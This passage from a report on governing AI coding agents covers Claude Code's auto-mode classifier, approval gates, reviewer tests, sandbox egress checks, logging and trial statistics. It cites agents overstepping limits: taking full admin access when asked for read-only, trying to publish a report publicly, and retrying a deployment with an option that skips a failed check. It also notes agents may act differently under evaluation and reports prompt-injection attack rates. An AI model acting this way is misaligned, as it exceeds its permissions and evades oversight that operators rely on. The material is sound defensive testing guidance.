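Under the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced with its five partner agencies, designers or operators, not the agentic system, decide when an action needs human approval. Auto mode appears to do the opposite, because the classifier decides whether an action runs unless a rule specifies otherwise. Claude Code notifies the user of refusals, but it asks the user to decide only after several refusals or if Claude chooses to ask.

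Defenders of auto mode can reply that people still write the rules. A company can forbid an action outright. It can also require a prompt for every push to shared code, and the classifier cannot remove that prompt. The classifier only applies written rules to the remaining cases, and it is a separate model that isn't trying to complete the agent's task. Because it never reads the agent's reasoning, it is also less likely to repeat the agent's mistake, which is the danger that prompted the agencies' advice.

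This reply works well for ask and deny rules, which ordinary software enforces. A company that lists its high-impact actions and writes such a rule for each has followed the agencies' advice, however the classifier handles other actions. The reply is less convincing for the soft rules, because in auto mode the classifier decides whether the user's words cover the action, and therefore whether a person needs to be asked. Misreading consent is the classifier's most common known error.

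Many users will also never write a rule and will rely on Anthropic's defaults, which are cautious but can't reflect what a particular company would find disastrous. A company's own soft rules may be weaker than it expects, because a developer can override them with a personal exception. Anthropic tells administrators to use centrally managed deny rules for anything that must never happen.

It is also unclear how independent the classifier is from the agent. In Claude Code, both are Claude models, so they may share blind spots that hiding the agent's messages from the classifier would not fix. None of the published tests measures how often both make the same mistake.

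Automatic review also makes responsibility harder to trace. When a finance manager approves a refund, the company can record what she saw and ask her why she agreed. Most Claude Code sessions now explain a refusal only with the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", which gives an investigator very little information. A company that relies on automatic review should keep the full session log and the version of the rules in force, and name a person responsible for those rules.

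In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. In August, when it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Some Anthropic customers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples are weak evidence of how common such habits are.

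The hotel booking company's migration shows why the advice matters even when the classifier makes no mistake. Auto mode blocks production migrations by default, but this is a soft rule, and an engineer overrides it by writing "run this migration on the live database". The classifier could then correctly treat the migration as authorized and allow a script that deletes 1,940 bookings. The engineer agreed only to merge duplicate accounts and did not know the script would also delete bookings. An ask rule for migrations, combined with a preview of the changes, would show a person the number of deletions before the script runs.

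## Testing whether the controls work

The hotel booking company can't tell from its settings whether an ask rule for migrations works. The agent may have another way into the database, or the reviewer may approve without reading. The company has to try to defeat each control, starting with the approval gate, because even a careful reviewer can't stop an action that never reaches them.

### Looking for ways around the gate

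For each high-impact action in its inventory, the team lists every route the agent could take. A refund could go through the refund tool, a script that calls the payment service, the service's website in a browser, or a second agent that can issue refunds. An engineer tries each route on a test account, using the agent's credentials and no approval, and every attempt should fail.

The engineer should make these attempts rather than asking the agent to make them. If the agent declines to issue an unapproved refund, the request never reaches the gate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, so an agent that declines in the test might not decline in production.

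The agencies recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval, and checking authorisation at every request. To check whether the system still accepts outdated permissions, the engineer can get a test refund approved, then try to use the approval twice, for a different payee, after it expires, and after the company withdraws the agent's permission.

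The engineer should also switch off the approval service and any reviewing model to confirm that actions stay blocked. Anthropic says that Cowork, for example, denies a call if its automatic check cannot run or finish.

### Testing reviewers with harmless stand-ins

The next test measures how many dangerous requests reviewers catch. Anthropic's tester study is a useful model because it changed only the text of a prompt, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. The hotel company could show its finance manager a $4,800 refund to an account unconnected with the booking, and set the gate to discard any approval. The account should also be a dummy, in case the gate lets the refund through.

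Real incidents make good test cases because they resemble ordinary work. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. Another agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site when it couldn't upload it to an internal drive. In a third case, from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a check and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

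The software should insert the stand-ins at random points, including late in long sessions, and record each one's position in the session, the reviewer's decision and the time taken. Random placement lets the company separate the effect of fatigue from differences between reviewers. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. If the company changes the approval card because of the results, it should test the new card on cases it didn't use to design it.

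### False alarms and decision times

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous request, so the company also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests refused. Suppose the manager refuses 12 of 20 stand-ins for dangerous requests, or 60%. If she refuses 5% of harmless requests, she is clearly telling the two apart, but if she refuses 55% of them, she is doing little better than guessing.

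Counting refusals isn't enough to find this rate. The classifier refused at least one request in about 10% of recent Claude Code sessions at Gusto, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. The count would be the same if most of the refusals were mistakes, so a second person with more time and information should examine a sample of refused requests and decide which were harmless.

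Decision times help identify requests that reviewers approved without reading. Anthropic's detailed traces for Claude Code record the wait for permission separately from the time a command takes to run. A long wait is ambiguous, since the reviewer may have been reading or away. A two-second wait is too short for a reviewer to have read a guest's email and compared two bank accounts.

### Trying to get data out of the sandbox

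The team can repeat the earlier isolation test with a fake password, trying to send the password through the proxy, directly, and inside a name lookup to servers the team controls. It should also try uploading to a site approved only for downloads and to a stranger's account on an approved site.

The team needs to check the receiving server as well as the sandbox, because a program may report an error when the password arrived and only the reply was blocked. The team should also confirm that a permitted site still works, since a broken connection would make every forbidden attempt fail too. If the sandbox has no network access, as in OpenAI's Codex by default, the team has to test the permitted connection from outside it.

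Planted secrets can also help test how the agent responds to prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* (2026) gives coding agents 35 tasks with planted instructions and 10 harmless ones, in a container with fake secrets and no network. No model raised a false alarm on the harmless tasks, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 26%. The test measures the agent's own resistance, so a good score doesn't show that the company's proxy works.

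### Restoring from backup against the clock

The company should restore its whole production database into an isolated system, using credentials the agent cannot reach. It should time the recovery from when somebody reports the loss until staff can find bookings and customers can log in. It should decide beforehand how long it can operate without the database and how much recent data it can accept losing.

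Restoring a small sample is a poor substitute for restoring the full database, because restoring one table in a minute is little evidence of how well a database a thousand times larger would restore. Someone who didn't write the recovery instructions should follow them during the test, since the person who wrote them may be away when the company has to recover its data. The test should also include revoking the agent's credentials, because an agent that still has them could delete the restored copy.

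### What failures look like in the records

Between tests, reviewers can use logs to spot a control that has stopped working. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists what Cowork can export about each permission decision, including the user, the session and whether the call was accepted. The log also records the source of the decision, such as a setting, a company's own program, or a person's temporary or permanent approval. OpenAI exports similar records from Codex, along with the connections its network proxy allowed or refused.

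A run of approvals that each took only a second or two suggests that the reviewer has stopped reading. But there may be an innocent explanation (the reviewer may have already studied the changes on another screen, for example), so the company should recheck some of those decisions before blaming anyone.

Broad standing permissions show up as many accepted calls that nobody reviewed at the time. They are common in Anthropic's June 2026 data. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a shell permission rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users. If they are, almost everyone with a handwritten rule had effectively allowed any shell command.

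In Anthropic's data, users started a quarter of their sessions with permission checks bypassed. If the same were true at another company, and dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, reviewers who caught 60% of the dangerous requests they saw would catch only 45% of all dangerous actions (0.75 × 60%). Standing rules would lower this further. The company should therefore count its bypassed sessions before relying on a catch rate. It can also prevent some of them with settings that users cannot override, as OpenAI does for its staff.

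Shared credentials are harder to spot, because the log records the key but not the program that used it. One sign is a key being used on two machines at once or for two unrelated jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own keys, partly because an attacker who steals a shared key can impersonate any agent that uses it.

The most serious sign that the controls are failing is an action with no matching approval. To find one, the company should check each refund on the payment service's list for an approval. The gate's own log would not include refunds that bypassed the gate. The agencies similarly recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs from independent monitoring.

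Logging can fail without warning. Cowork's log exporter runs inside the virtual machine, and the network rules silently drop traffic to unlisted domains. A company that forgets to list its log server will receive no logs and could mistake that for a lack of activity. By default, the export also omits the details of each call. When an administrator includes them, the export cuts off each value after 512 characters. A dangerous line at the end of a long script might therefore not appear, so the approval gate needs to store the full call.

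### How many trials are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches every stand-in. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of *n* independent catches in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no complications in more than 30 operations.

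Sixty clean trials therefore rule out only miss rates above 5%. A reviewer who misses 5% would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of a perfect score. Ruling out miss rates above 1% takes about 300 clean trials. At one stand-in per working day, even 60 trials would take 12 weeks. The formula also applies to backups. Thirty clean restores rule out only failure rates above 10%, which is the rate assumed for the unreliable backup in the earlier calculation.

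Most tests will produce some misses. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is often too narrow for small tests. With no misses it has zero width, as if the miss rate were certainly zero. They recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval. For an observed miss rate *q* in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

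[*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Anthropic's classifier missed about 9 of 52 overeager actions, so *q* is 17.3%. The formula gives 19.6% ± 10.2 percentage points, or roughly 9% to 30%. The usual method would have given 7% to 28%. With so few cases, the company couldn't tell whether the classifier misses one overeager action in ten or one in four.

### Why 720 attempts are not 720 trials

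Both formulas assume independent trials, but the Trajectory Labs test ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times. If Claude resists a planted instruction once, it will probably resist the same instruction again, so the later runs add less information than new scenarios would.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for this loss, called the design effect, which comes from the survey statistician Kish. With ten runs per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 9*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar the results within a scenario are. Dividing 720 by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

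| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective trials | Approximate upper bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs are independent) | 1 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 180 | 1.7% |
| 1 (all ten runs always agree) | 10 | 72 | 4.2% |

The middle row matches an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), where the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. On one real reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

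The Trajectory Labs results can't show which row is right, because every attempt against Claude in auto mode failed. Resampling whole groups of related results, a common remedy that *evalci* (2026) implements in software, doesn't help here because every resample would also contain no successes. The cautious choice is to count 72 trials. Even 72 may be too many, since the attacks were all optimised against the same older model and may share weaknesses. A real attacker can also keep changing an attack until it works, which a fixed set of scenarios doesn't measure.

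Repeating scenarios is still useful when some attacks succeed. Codex with Auto-review let through 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). Those could have come from five scenarios that nearly always worked, which would point to a few specific gaps, or from 42 that each worked once, which would suggest that the defence is slightly unreliable everywhere.

The hotel company faces the same problem if it makes 60 stand-ins by changing the names in six templates, or shows all 60 to one manager. It should write varied stand-ins and spread them across its reviewers.

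### When to accept a control and when to retest it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents as their models, tools and access change. When the company gets a new reviewing model, it should run the same cases through the old and new versions and compare the results case by case. Miller shows that this usually detects a difference with fewer cases than comparing two overall averages.

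All thresholds in the table are illustrative. Catching 38 of 60 stand-ins puts the lower end of the Wilson interval just above 50%, and missing 19 of 300 puts the upper end just below 10%.

| Control | Test | Passing result | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Try every known route without a valid approval | Every attempt fails | A new tool, credential or connected service |
| Human reviewers | Insert 60 varied stand-ins and check a sample of refusals | At least 38 caught, with under 5% of harmless requests refused | New reviewers, a new approval card or a sharp rise in requests |
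| Reviewing model | Run 300 different dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones | At most 19 missed and 10 false alarms | A new model or changed rules |
| Sandbox and egress control | Try to send out a fake password | Nothing arrives, permitted sites work and the log shows each attempt | A change to the sandbox, proxy or allowlist |
| Credentials | Search everything the agent can read and test each key's powers | No shared keys and no unnecessary powers | A new credential, tool or agent |
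| Standing permissions | Inspect settings and count bypassed sessions | No rule allows arbitrary code outside the sandbox, and no session bypasses checks | A product update or new users |
| Backup | Restore the full database | Service returns within two hours, with at most one day's data lost | A change of database, storage or backup software |
| Records | Match a month of high-impact actions to approvals | Every action has its own approval | A change to logging or network rules |
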